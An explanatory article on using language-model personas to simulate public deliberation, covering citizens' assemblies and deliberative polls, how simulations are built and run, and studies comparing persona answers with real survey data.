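# Simulating Public Deliberation with Language-Model Personas

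## Public deliberation and the proposal to simulate it

Simulated public deliberation uses large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to play citizens discussing a policy question. A researcher gives the model descriptions of many people, has it write as each of them in turn, and uses the transcript to preview or supplement a real public discussion. Political scientists have studied public deliberation for decades, but the technique of simulating it with language models dates only from about 2023.

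### Deliberation, minipublics and deliberative polls

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons and opposing views before judging a public question. Political theorists contrast it with aggregation, which counts the preferences people already hold, as an election or ordinary opinion poll does. In the deliberative view, a law's legitimacy depends partly on the reasons citizens can give one another for it. Theorists disagree about where good discussion should lead. According to *A Replica for our Democracies?* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2025), Jürgen Habermas looks for rational consensus, Jon Elster for preferences that change under argument, and Joshua Cohen for reasoned consensus, with a vote if consensus fails. Practice often combines deliberation and aggregation. In participatory budgeting, for example, residents discuss how to spend public money and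 then vote on it.

A minipublic is a randomly selected group of citizens who receive time, information and facilitation to deliberate. It is a purer case of deliberation than a parliament, whose members also bargain and campaign. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly, which has 50 to 250 members according to Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* Organisers usually recruit by "civic lottery". They send out invitations at random, then draw from the people who accept a group that matches the wider population on gender, age, geography and some measure of income or education. Comparing such processes for the OECD in 2020, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that 59% used this two-stage method and that in 79% the members heard and questioned invited experts. The members then work towards recommendations the whole group can support, though the public authority can nearly always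 reject them. IO+'s *Citizens' Climate Assembly* (2025) describes a recent Dutch assembly on climate policy that brought together 175 people aged 16 to 80 over seven weekends.

A deliberative poll is a minipublic whose members answer a survey before and after they learn about and discuss the issues. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers survey a random sample and invite its members to spend a weekend in one place. The participants get balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and ask competing experts and politicians questions drafted in their groups. They then answer the original survey again. In a 2011 poll on Korean unification, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, while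 agreement that South Korea should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%.

Fishkin's centre interprets such shifts as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed. That is a claim about millions of people who never attended, and it rests on the random sample: if the people in the room resemble the country, what happened to them would plausibly have happened to others. (The centre also reports dramatic changes at every event so far. Its own tables include shifts as small as two points, and fees from the trademarked name support its research.)

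Deliberation produces considered judgements. According to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), it also brings out the arguments and evidence behind a disagreement, which shows policymakers where the contention lies and gives citizens an ordered view of positions other than their own. A minipublic could therefore be worth holding even if it changed nobody's mind.

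### Why there are so few of them

Minipublics are expensive. In the OECD figures that Česnulaitytė tabulated, a citizens' assembly cost about €1.8 million on average and a citizens' jury, which is smaller, about €67,000. The table has no figure for deliberative polls. Local assemblies cost less, but their official budgets can understate the full cost. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the city paid $150,000, but private money and volunteered staff time brought the real value close to $500,000, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*. Ireland's parliament set up five assemblies in nine years, which cost taxpayers more than €6.8 million, according to Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* (2025).

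Time is the harder limit when a decision is urgent. Processes in the OECD comparison averaged 3.7 full meeting days over 6.6 weeks, and about half of those with a known preparation time needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. Kettering Foundation guidance, reprinted by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, lists issues that require an immediate response as unsuited to public deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that people with more time or better organisation can be over-represented in such forums, and that face-to-face methods do not scale to very large groups.

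Researchers who want to learn which kind of minipublic works best cannot pause a real assembly, change a rule and start it again. Each assembly happens in its own political setting, so a lesson from an environmental assembly in one region may not carry over to health policy in another. Laboratory experiments are easier to repeat, but Novelli and colleagues point out that these experiments remove much of that setting, and people who know that researchers are watching may hold back unpopular opinions.

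### Language models, personas and the origin of the idea

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability $P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ to every possible next token $x_t$, given the text so far. It then draws a token from this distribution and adds it to the text. Developers fit these probabilities to enormous amounts of human writing, much of which is people arguing about public affairs.

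A persona works through the same mechanism. It is a description of a person that might give an age, a region and an occupation, and sometimes a life story or past survey answers. The researcher places it in the text before the question, which makes some continuations more likely than others. A model told to speak as a retired fisherman will tend to answer a question about fuel taxes differently from one told to speak as a nursing student. An agent is one running instance of the model that plays one persona. The agents in a simulated discussion commonly share the same underlying model, so the fisherman and the student may differ only in the description and the conversation that each instance receives.

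Researchers can ask a persona to choose from a list of options or to answer in its own words. Most researchers use a list because the answers are easy to count. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of social simulation in *Too Open for Opinion?* and found that only 11 had any open-text component. They argue that this wastes a strength of language models, since free text can bring up concerns and minority views that nobody thought to put on the list. The choice of format matters for deliberation, where people's reasons are at least as important as the positions they take.

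The proposal to simulate public deliberation combines ideas from two 2023 papers. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had a language model answer survey questions as people with the demographic characteristics of a target population, a technique known as silicon sampling. The simulated answers reproduced some aggregate survey distributions, though later researchers have treated this result with more caution. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues gave agents personas and memories and placed them in a small sandbox town resembling the computer game *The Sims*. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe social behaviour emerging there without any human involvement.

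Neither paper was meant to simulate a minipublic. The simulated respondents in the first answered alone, and the inhabitants of the town in the second talked to one another but did not represent a real population. Simulated deliberation combines a simulated version of a real population, as in the first paper, with conversation between its members, as in the second. It differs from AI mediation, another active field, in which real people deliberate and a model helps by summarising their views or drafting statements they might all accept.

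### What the proposals ask for

Rountree and Gastil (2026), two scholars of deliberation, made the broadest case for simulation. They define it as using generative AI to run hypothetical deliberations, with human participants or on their behalf. They want it to be a tool for "deliberation-making" rather than "decision-making", and they take the first term from the political scientist Simon Niemeyer. The output should help people think about a choice that they then make themselves.

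For their demonstration, Rountree and Gastil had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, invent a cast of participants, then used a series of prompts to lead it through the stages of a deliberation. In a discussion of mental health in schools, a counsellor complained that students wait weeks for an appointment, a student asked for counsellors who understand different cultures, and a teacher worried about who would see the records. Rountree and Gastil concede that the exchange is tidier than real talk. They also leave open whether such a group can reach high-quality judgements, and they put empirical testing outside the scope of their essay. Their argument is therefore about what simulations would be good for if they worked.

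Rountree and Gastil develop most fully the idea of using simulations to train facilitators, the people who chair small-group discussions. A trainee would watch a simulated discussion and step in at any moment, and the agents would respond to the intervention, ignore it or misunderstand it. Afterwards the agents could fill in a satisfaction survey, and the trainee could run the same group again with a different approach. Several trainees could start from an identical prompt, which would make their results comparable in a way that isn't possible with human groups. They also propose a session with an experienced facilitator, who could describe difficulties that real people would have caused but the agents did not.

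The proposal includes an emergency scenario in which a public health official in New Zealand learns of a new virus that somewhat resembles COVID-19. Having tried out simulations in calmer times, she could simulate a discussion of quarantine rules and travel limits in minutes. She might spend an hour editing a five-page summary, then gather reactions from real people in the affected communities within the first 72 hours, giving them the summary as a draft to object to. By comparison, organisers put together Oregon's assembly on recovery from COVID-19 quickly by the usual standards, but it did not meet until July and August 2020, when the controversies were already fully developed.

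Rountree and Gastil discuss other uses more briefly. Agents could voice perspectives missing from a human group, such as a class of students with similar backgrounds, though they confine this use to low-stakes settings and warn against using it to avoid recruiting marginalised people. Researchers could run experiments with the whole deliberation as the unit of analysis, which is prohibitively expensive with humans, or at least use simulations to form hypotheses. Teachers could let students practise deliberating without weeks of preparation.

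Rountree and Gastil reject AI as a substitute for engaging the people a decision affects, and borrow the philosopher Cristina Lafont's charge that a full substitute would be an "anti-democratic shortcut". Yet they also propose that local governments short of money could run a simulation in place of an advisory minipublic. These positions are consistent if the alternative in such places is no deliberation at all. But a council with a cheap simulation may stop looking for the money to hold a real minipublic. People who take part in real deliberations often come away with more knowledge of the issue and more political confidence, and residents would not get these benefits from a discussion among agents.

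Novelli and colleagues, writing in a 2026 issue of *AI & Society*, have a narrower purpose. They want to test the rules of deliberation before anyone applies them to real people, and they propose doing so in a "digital twin" of a whole deliberating community. The term comes from manufacturing and aerospace, where it means a computer model of a physical thing, such as an engine, updated by a stream of data to match the original. In work on simulated respondents, it usually means a persona built from one real person's answers or interview to predict that person. Novelli and colleagues want to avoid such personas, as they explain in *Testing Deliberative Democracy Through Digital Twins*, a condensed version of the paper. To protect privacy, they ask for "noisy" hypothetical personas with representative traits.

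To build such a simulation, designers would take the make-up of a city from official statistics and patterns of behaviour (who posts, who only reads, who replies to whom) from online participation platforms. They would give each agent attributes and rules of conduct, such as how likely it is to change its position when a respected participant makes a well-supported argument. Social scientists have built rule-based models of this kind since at least 2000. Language models would add memory, reasoning and speech. The designers would then simulate a past event whose outcome they know, such as last year's participatory budget, and adjust the model until its results match that outcome. Finally, they would test it on data they did not use for the adjustment, to see whether it can predict anything new.

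A designer could use the twin to compare random recruitment with weighted recruitment and see which groups drop out, or to compare one long session with several short ones. She could also try a consensus rule and a majority vote on the same agents. Novelli and colleagues would rely on real data for what happens after a deliberation, such as how people react to a published report, because those reactions depend too much on context to simulate. They say they do not want to replace real communities with replicas.

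The paper by Novelli and colleagues reports no simulation results and mentions only findings that a twin might produce. Those findings would depend heavily on the rules of behaviour that the builders write into the twin. If they assume that poorer residents lose interest quickly, the twin will show poorer residents dropping out. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that such oversimplified behaviour can bias the outcome, and suspect that twins for single issues are more feasible than a replica of an entire community.

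In other proposals, the agent acts on behalf of a real person, its principal. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) traces the idea of digital twins as political representatives back almost a decade. Low and colleagues have launched a version of this idea on their public platform, Habermolt, where an agent interviews its user, records the user's views, and takes part in deliberations while the user is away. The user can inspect and correct what the agent submits. A delegate agent is an agent of this kind, one that takes part in a real process for a named person.

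### Four claims that a simulation can make

Suppose a town plans to close its main street to cars, and an official simulates a discussion of the plan among a hundred personas. She could make four claims based on the simulation, each of which depends on a different assumption.

1. The simulation surfaces arguments. For this to hold, the transcript must contain reasons that people in the town actually have, including some that the official would otherwise have missed.
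2. The simulation matches the population's opinions. For this to hold, the agents' answers before any discussion must be distributed as the residents' answers are, within groups such as shopkeepers or pensioners as well as in total.
3. The simulation reproduces how discussion changes opinions. For this to hold, agents must change position because of what other participants contribute, and in the same direction and to about the same extent as residents would.
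4. An agent in the simulation speaks for a particular person. For this to hold, the agent must take the positions that this one resident would take herself, including on questions she has never answered.

Jang and colleagues draw the main distinction in this list, between argument surfacing, where a simulation only brings out arguments and perspectives for people to inspect, and population simulation, which describes how a real public's opinions are distributed or would change. Only population simulation has to get the proportions of opinion right. If one agent in an argument-surfacing simulation raises the problem of wheelchair access to the pharmacy, the official has learned something useful whether 2% or 40% of residents share the concern.

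In population simulation, matching a town's opinions before a discussion does not guarantee that the agents' opinions will change as residents' would. The agents could start at the town's true 55% in favour and then drift to 90% for reasons unrelated to one another's arguments. Even if the final figure is correct, the agents can have reached it in a way that no resident would. Evidence for the claim about change therefore has to include measurements of real people's opinions before and after they talked, which are much rarer than opinion surveys.

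Speaking for a person is different from predicting a group's total, because errors about individuals can cancel out in the total. A simulation might get a town's split of opinion exactly right and still be wrong about half the people in it. Low and colleagues cite a formal standard from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same collective outcome with the agent as it would have reached with the person. This standard is loose because one participant seldom changes the result in a large group, so an agent could misstate the person's views and still pass.

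The proposals depend on different claims in the list. Practice for students and a voice for absent perspectives need little more than argument surfacing. Facilitator training needs agents that react to an intervention somewhat as people do. The sandbox of Novelli and colleagues depends on a demanding form of the claim about change, since its agents must respond realistically to a different rule as well as to a different argument. Habermolt depends on the claim about particular persons. Rountree and Gastil's emergency consultation is the least stable case, because the claim it depends on can change with how the transcript is used. As long as the health official treats the transcript as a draft for communities to correct, she relies on it only for arguments. If the replies come in late and she tells her minister that the public would accept a quarantine, she is making a claim about the population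 from the same transcript.

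## How a simulated deliberation is built and run

Anyone who simulates a deliberation has to decide which agents take part, how they talk, when to ask for their opinions and what form the result should take. Any of these decisions can determine the result before an agent makes an argument.

### Where the personas come from

The quickest method is to have the model generate the participants. Rountree and Gastil ask for ten people with different relations to the issue. For mental health in schools, the resulting stakeholders included a principal, a state legislator, a counsellor, a student and a teacher. A civic lottery would mostly pick people with no such role. The researcher supplies only the topic, and the model's output determines which perspectives are included.

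A demographic persona specifies a few facts about a person, and the model supplies the opinions. Jang and colleagues tried one-line personas giving sex, age group, education and region. Their fuller personas come from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a public collection of census-based profiles, each with a written life story. They took 640 profiles, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region, so the pool is balanced rather than proportional to the population. Even a life story seldom settles what a person thinks about recycling policy, so the model still has to guess.

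The model's answers can depend heavily on how the personas are written. When asked whether Korea should put renewable-energy technology ahead of recycling technology, 76% of the one-line personas chose renewables, but only 12% of the personas with life stories did, although the same model answered for both. A researcher who had tried only one format would have reported a large majority for one side, whereas in the human survey 51% chose renewables.

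Personas can take some of their opinions from survey records. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming library that draws a respondent from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US citizens, and turns that person's demographics and political views into a persona. The library uses the survey's weights when it draws respondents, so a large set of personas should match the country's make-up. Users can also restrict the draw, for example to Californians under 40. Each persona has a combination of traits and views that a real person had, but the model still supplies the reasons for those views and any opinion the survey didn't cover.

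Some records contain very little. For their simulation of a Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, Jang and colleagues had only each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation, party and opinion on the reactors. They chose 498 records so that the mix of opinions matched the real panel's. In the main runs, they withheld the opinion from the agents to see whether the model could reproduce it from the other five facts.

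An interview can capture reasons in a person's own words, as Habermolt's agent does with its users, but the model has to extrapolate to anything the interviewer didn't raise. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) used value profiles derived from clustering the answers of real assembly participants. Each profile describes an outlook that several people share, so the model has to turn it into an individual.

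Fine-tuning, or training a model further on selected text, changes the model itself rather than the persona's description. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned models on transcripts of court hearings, school board meetings and council meetings, with tags for what each turn does, such as proposing a motion. This gives the models examples of how particular people behave in meetings. But many of these people are judges, councillors and board members, who may behave quite differently from someone who has just accepted an invitation to a citizens' assembly.

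### One model writing every part

Rountree and Gastil run their whole deliberation inside one ChatGPT conversation. Their prompts take the model through these steps:

1. Write ten paragraph-long personas for a policy question.
2. Say whether any stakeholder group is missing, and rewrite the ten to include it.
3. Note the purpose, which is to produce five policy options with pros, cons and trade-offs that reflect the participants' range of views.
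4. Split the participants into two groups and take in background information from the user.
5. Write each group's discussion of the values at stake, then merge the two lists of values.
6. Mix the groups, have each suggest ten options, and merge those lists.
7. Mix the groups again, have them assess every option, and connect each pro, con or trade-off to one of the values.
8. Rank the options as each participant would.

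The sequence follows a recognised order for good deliberation, in which values come before solutions. Checking for missing groups is a useful precaution, even if the same model that overlooked a group also does the checking.

Several of the prompts also guarantee part of the result. Because the user asks for five options with pros and cons, the model will produce them even if a real group would not have got that far. The first group's discussion is already in the conversation when the model writes the second group's, so a value that appears in both lists may be a repetition. In the final prompt, the user tells the model to make the rankings fit the personas' values, so a good fit is not evidence of careful reasoning. The personas don't rank anything at the start, so the method can't show whether the discussion changed any opinions. None of this matters much to an official who only wants a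 list of considerations to check with real people.

Agreement can also come too easily when one model writes every character. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations scripted by one model with conversations between two separate agents. Each character had a private goal, such as buying a chair for $80 from someone asking $100. In the bargaining scenarios, the scripts always ended in a deal, whereas separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. The gap remained even when the agents could see each other's goals, which suggests that the scripts' advantage came partly from one model controlling both sides. Human raters nevertheless found the scripts more natural.

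The effect that Zhou and colleagues found may not be the same size in deliberation, because they used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which are now very old models, and because people in a citizens' assembly have less to hide than people bargaining over a chair. But a model that writes both sides of an argument can still settle it by making one side concede.

*OSynth* (2026), a project on how well models understand meetings, lists other signs of a model-written transcript: a clean narrative arc, smooth changes of speaker and almost no topics that are raised and then forgotten. The project has a second model rewrite the text in the style of a real meeting, with interruptions, digressions and an ending that trails off. The new transcript looks more like a real meeting, but the second model has to keep the key decisions, so the outcome is the same as in the tidy version.

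### Six agents in a room

Jang and colleagues use a separate agent for each persona. They first ask every persona the policy question in private, then place six agents, three from each side, in a discussion without a moderator. Each agent speaks once per round in random order for three rounds, for 18 turns in total. For each turn, the model receives the agent's profile, the issue, the two positions, the full transcript so far, and an instruction to continue the discussion and give a view in two to four sentences.

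How personas are assigned to rooms affects what a simulated deliberation can show. On one question, 97% of the personas wanted to prepare for floods and heat waves before expanding renewable energy. A balanced room gives half its seats to the 3% who disagreed. This is a good way to hear both sides, but six personas picked at random from this pool would usually include no dissenters. On another question, about parental leave and flexible work, too few personas took the minority side to fill balanced rooms.

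The prompt also omits the agent's earlier answer, so an agent selected as a supporter of one position may open by arguing for the other. When Jang and colleagues added a line to the first prompt restating the agent's position, far fewer agents changed sides. A researcher could therefore make the simulated public more or less persuadable by including or omitting that line.

### Who speaks, and what the others see

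Simulations commonly randomize the speaking order within each round, as Flechtner does with five agents and two rounds. Merrill and Srivastava have their agents speak in a fixed rotation until a simulated clock runs out. Both methods give every agent an equal share of the talk, which is rare in real meetings.

*Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets agents decide whether to speak. Before every turn, each agent updates a private record of its opinion, how far others contradict it, how risky speaking would be and whether it wants to speak. If several want to, the one with the shortest estimated thinking time speaks. Yang and colleagues compared this self-selection rule with a fixed rotation in a simulated town hall on compulsory solar panels. The private records were good predictors of which agents wanted to speak, but hardly predicted which of those agents got to. The turn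 rule mattered much more for that. A willing agent's odds of getting the floor were about 3.3 times as high under self-selection as under rotation. How often a view comes up in such a transcript therefore depends partly on the rule for taking turns.

Koursaris, Domalis and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, reject self-selection because the model's own habits would then determine who takes part. Their system, Chorus, uses a random process to decide when each agent posts in an online discussion. Every agent has a rate $\lambda$, its expected number of posts per minute. In a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate, the probability of exactly $k$ posts in $t$ minutes is

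$$P(N(t)=k) = \frac{(\lambda t)^k e^{-\lambda t}}{k!}.$$

In a 20-minute test with ten agents discussing extreme weather, the most active advocate was set to post 1.2 times per minute and the expert 0.4 times, which gives about 24 and 8 expected posts. Two advocates posted the most and the expert the least, as their settings predicted. However, the expert never replied to anyone, although it was set to reply to others in 60% of its posts. Koursaris and colleagues attribute this to a low reply probability, but their own table contradicts that explanation.

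Thirty experts, all involved in the project behind the platform, rated the realism of the discussion at 4.6 out of 5. Koursaris and colleagues acknowledge that the experts did not compare it with a discussion written by a single model, so it isn't known whether the elaborate timing makes the discussion any more realistic.

Memory limits what an agent can respond to. Jang and colleagues give their agents the whole transcript, while Merrill and Srivastava give theirs only the last 1,024 tokens, roughly 700 or 800 words. In a long council meeting, an agent with that limit can't answer an objection from the previous agenda item. Yang and colleagues compared agents that kept the latest turns with agents that summarised the discussion. The agents with summaries reported feeling more pressure to stay silent, by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that a summary may make the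 dominant opinion stand out more.

Plurals lets the user choose how agents interact. Agents can work alone in parallel, pass their answers down a chain, debate in pairs or form a network in which some agents read what others wrote. The user can give one participant more influence by passing its answer to more of the others. Another instruction tells agents how to use what they read. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran debates on real ballot measures in two versions that differed only in one line, which asked for either rational or emotional arguments. Crowdworkers could tell which line had produced which text 89% of the time, so the prompt is the first thing to check if a simulated public sounds unusually reasonable.

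A moderator in Plurals summarises the discussion afterwards, following its own instructions, but takes no part in it. One sample program asks 20 agents for ways to encourage recycling and tells the moderator to select the most novel ideas. Someone who reads only that summary will think the group was more inventive than it was.

### Asking agents what they think

Jang and colleagues survey their agents before the discussion and after each round. Each time, they ask every agent which of the same two positions is closer to its view. The positions have no labels such as A and B, since models can favour a label. Their order is random for each persona but stays fixed over the rounds. There is no neutral option, so an undecided agent has to pick a side.

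The researchers keep each agent's survey answers out of the discussion, so neither the other agents nor the agent itself sees them later. If an agent's earlier vote appeared in its next prompt, the agent might repeat it for consistency. Rountree and Gastil's participants, by contrast, express their preferences once, at the end of a conversation that contains everything anyone has said.

The answers also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If the model gives a token the probability $P(x)$, then at temperature $T$ it draws from

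$$P_T(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y P(y)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, this is the model's own distribution. As $T$ approaches 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Suppose a hundred personas each have a 60% chance, at a temperature of 1, of supporting the closure of a street to cars. About 60 of them will support it at that temperature, but all hundred will at 0, making a mild preference look unanimous. Jang and colleagues used 0 for the survey and 1 for the discussion. When they repeated the survey at 1, the answers were about as far from real public opinion as before, so temperature does not explain the mismatch in their case.

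Surveys before and after a discussion can show that agents changed their stances but not why. Jang and colleagues add two control conditions. In a sealed monologue, each agent speaks and answers the surveys as usual but sees only its own earlier turns. In the other condition, agents answer the survey repeatedly without discussion. If opinions shift as much in the monologues as in the group discussions, the other participants can't be the main cause of the shift. In five of the six models, the average result was nearly the same in the monologues and the discussions.

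Besides measuring stances, Yang and colleagues have their agents rate their own tension and fear of isolation at every step. These ratings agree closely with one another, as one would expect when a single model produces them all. Yang and colleagues warn against treating them as validated measures of human psychology.

### What comes out at the end

A vote is the simplest output to report and the easiest to misread. In *AGORA* (2026), a simulation of transit planning, agents propose, criticise, vote and revise. The simulation does not attempt realistic behaviour. Its stated purpose is to see how sensitive the outcome is to the settings, so finding that a setting changes the vote is useful.

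Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, use simulated voters to test software. Their version of a deliberative poll is an online vote among the members of an organisation. Members arrive one at a time, see a list of recommended arguments for each side, vote, and may endorse an existing argument or write a new one. The aim is to find out whether the lists show people the full range of reasons. For one member and one side, the measure is

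$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{distinct reasons in the recommended list}}{\text{distinct reasons anyone has submitted so far}}.$$

With 1,000 members, average coverage was about 0.81 with 20 recommendations per side and 0.46 with five. Early voters did worse than late ones because few arguments existed yet. Alssadi and colleagues also simulated an attack in which a quarter of the members flooded the system with arguments that all made the same two points. Coverage fell to 0.34, or to 0.46 if the software gave less weight to links between arguments that few members had submitted.

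These findings concern a ranking method, and agents that mostly follow rules are good enough for studying one. The same agents would be useless for predicting the vote, because the simulator gives each agent a random opinion between −1 and 1, and the agent votes yes if the number is positive, whatever arguments it reads. The average result of 495 votes to 505 is what a random draw should produce.

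A consensus statement can be misleading, because a model told to find common ground will usually write something that sounds like common ground. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) object that systems for simulated debate tend to deliver a single consensus even where the people affected have conflicting interests. Their system treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. A model or the user first chooses the stakeholders and gives each a demographic identity and a system of values. The agents then make proposals and raise objections, and they must quote any argument they object to. The final report sets out the positions and assesses them by several standards, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

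In KITA AI, an agent also concedes any objection it leaves unanswered. This keeps the debate moving, but an agent can lose a point because the model overlooked the objection or the rounds ran out. A human participant might ignore an objection just because they think it is silly. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that nobody should regard the output as a consultation with the population, and that experts need to interpret the reasons in it.

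Other designs build disagreement into the roles. In *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes over data centres, two personas receive the same evidence, the second responds to the first, and a table summarises where they differ. In *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), a security-minded conservative, a risk-tolerant innovator and a pragmatist are each permanently assigned a different policy option to advocate. They write position papers, criticise one another's options and defend their own, and then separate agents evaluate the whole debate. The advocates' roles prevent them from agreeing, so only the evaluators' judgements can count as a finding. Each option also always has the same advocate, so an option may win because of who argued for it.

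## Survey comparisons: whether personas answer like the people they stand for

Researchers can test a simulated public before the discussion starts by giving the personas a survey that real people have already answered and comparing the answers. A simulation that fails this test is unlikely to be accurate later, because agents that start with the wrong opinions bring the wrong disagreements into the discussion.

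### Three ways to get a population wrong

Suppose eight residents of a town, four shopkeepers and four pensioners, rate a plan to close the main street to cars on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). The table compares their ratings with those from three imaginary simulations, each with a different fault.

| | Shopkeepers | Pensioners | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
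| Real residents | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 |
| Wrong average | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| Too little spread within groups | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 |
| Wrong differences between groups | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

An official who checks only the overall average will not notice that the last two simulations would mislead her about the discussion. The simulation with too little spread leaves out the shopkeeper who likes the plan and the pensioner who dislikes it, the people most likely to surprise the others. In the simulation with the wrong group differences, the shopkeepers favour the plan more than the pensioners do, so she would go to the wrong people to hear objections. She would miss this error even if she compared the full distributions, because the eight ratings in that row, taken together, are exactly the real ones.

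A standard identity splits the variance of the ratings $Y$ into a part within groups $G$ and a part between them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid G)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid G]).$$

For the real residents, the sum is 5 + 1 = 6. For the simulation with too little spread, it is 0 + 1 = 1. The simulation with the groups swapped also gets 5 + 1 = 6, so its fault is visible only when we check which group is higher.

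On a yes-or-no question, the share $p$ of a group that answers yes determines the variance, $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the group divides evenly and about 0.02 when 98% agree. A simulation that exaggerates a majority therefore also understates how much the group disagrees.

### Early optimism and early doubt

Argyle, Busby and colleagues, whose 2023 paper introduced silicon sampling, gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, profiles of real respondents to the American National Election Studies between 2012 and 2020. Each profile included race, gender, age, ideology and party. The model predicted the person's presidential vote or listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of this literature, the predicted votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, but the method failed for independents.

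That failure suggests that much of the success came from the party affiliation in the profiles. Knowing that someone is a strong Republican is nearly enough to predict their vote, but an independent's profile contains no such clue. Few questions a town would put to a minipublic divide people so clearly by party.

The doubts began in the same year, when Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of Americans in many demographic groups. According to the summary in *AI-generated survey data*, every one of those groups resembled the general public more closely than any model did. Training with human feedback, which developers use to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, made the match worse. Jang and colleagues cite later work showing that such alignment scores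 depend partly on how models react to a question's format, so a low score isn't always evidence of a different opinion.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, returned to the American election survey with a newer model, ChatGPT 3.5. Their personas rated social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from cold to warm. The average ratings looked plausible, but the answers varied too little. Bisbee and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how people's traits relate to their feelings, such as how much warmer one party's supporters feel towards a group than otherwise similar people do. In the synthetic data, 48% of these estimates were wrong, and some had the opposite sign from the human ones, which would lead a researcher to conclude that supporters feel colder towards a group when they actually feel warmer, or the reverse.

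All of these models are now obsolete, and one could reasonably hope that the problems went away with them.

### Eight policy questions and 640 Korean personas

Jang and colleagues tested that hope with models from 2026. They took four questions from the Korea Environment Institute's 2025 survey of 3,008 people and four from a government survey of 2,800 adults aged 20 to 49 about the low birth rate. They turned each question into a choice between two policies. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, answered as each of the 640 census-based personas with life stories, and then five other models did the same: GPT-6-luna, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1, Claude-Haiku-5.5 and Qwen-3.8-flash. The table gives the percentage who preferred the policy named first.

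| Choice | Korean public | GPT-6-sol personas | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 68 | 90 | 69–100 |
| Penalties over voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 1–43 |
| Flood and heat defences over renewable energy | 70 | 97 | 81–100 |
| Renewable technology over recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 12–71 |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 80–100 |
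| Childcare support over a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 43–92 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 56 | 11 | 2–11 |
| Easier housing loans over reserved housing for families | 53 | 98 | 16–100 |

On average, the GPT-6-sol personas' answers were 31 points away from the public's. The other models were 23 to 31 points away, and GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Guessing 50% for every question would have been off by about 9 points, because the Korean public, unlike the personas, was fairly evenly divided on most of these choices.

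On five of the eight questions, all six models erred in the same direction. Support for tax benefits was 11% or less among every model's personas, although a majority of the public preferred them to cash. Averaging several models' answers would not remove these shared errors. But on housing, almost all the personas from the two GPT-6 models favoured easier loans, while a majority from each of the other four models opposed them, so the choice of model would have decided which side appeared to win.

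The gaps were also large within individual groups, averaging 29 points across the groups and at least 21 points in every group. Jang and colleagues then applied a more lenient test, checking whether the personas put the same group ahead when one group in the survey supported a policy more than another. In 110 such comparisons, the GPT-6-sol personas matched the human direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10, about what coin flips would produce. None of the six models got a majority right. Even in the 39 comparisons where the human groups differed by more than 5 points, which made the true direction clearer, the GPT-6-sol personas reversed it 19 times and matched it 14 times.

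Some of the mistakes look like reasonable guesses. Married personas were much more likely than single ones to favor childcare support (88% against 60%), but among real Koreans, single people were slightly more likely to favor it (62% against 55%). On the choice between the environment and growth, the personas correctly showed women and older people favoring the environment more. But their support for the environment also rose with education, reaching 98% among graduates, whereas in the survey it was highest, at 87%, among people who had not gone beyond middle school.

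To measure spread within groups, the researchers went back to the surveys' original questionnaire, in which people pick their first and second choices from a longer list. Two human respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 4 to 8% of the time, depending on the question. Two GPT-6-sol personas matched in the same way did so 46 to 47% of the time. On a question with nine options, the human respondents chose all 36 possible pairs between them, and the personas chose 19. Some of the human variety is probably noise, since people tick boxes carelessly or have no settled view, and a model at temperature 0 has no equivalent of that. But it would take a great deal of carelessness to explain a gap this large.

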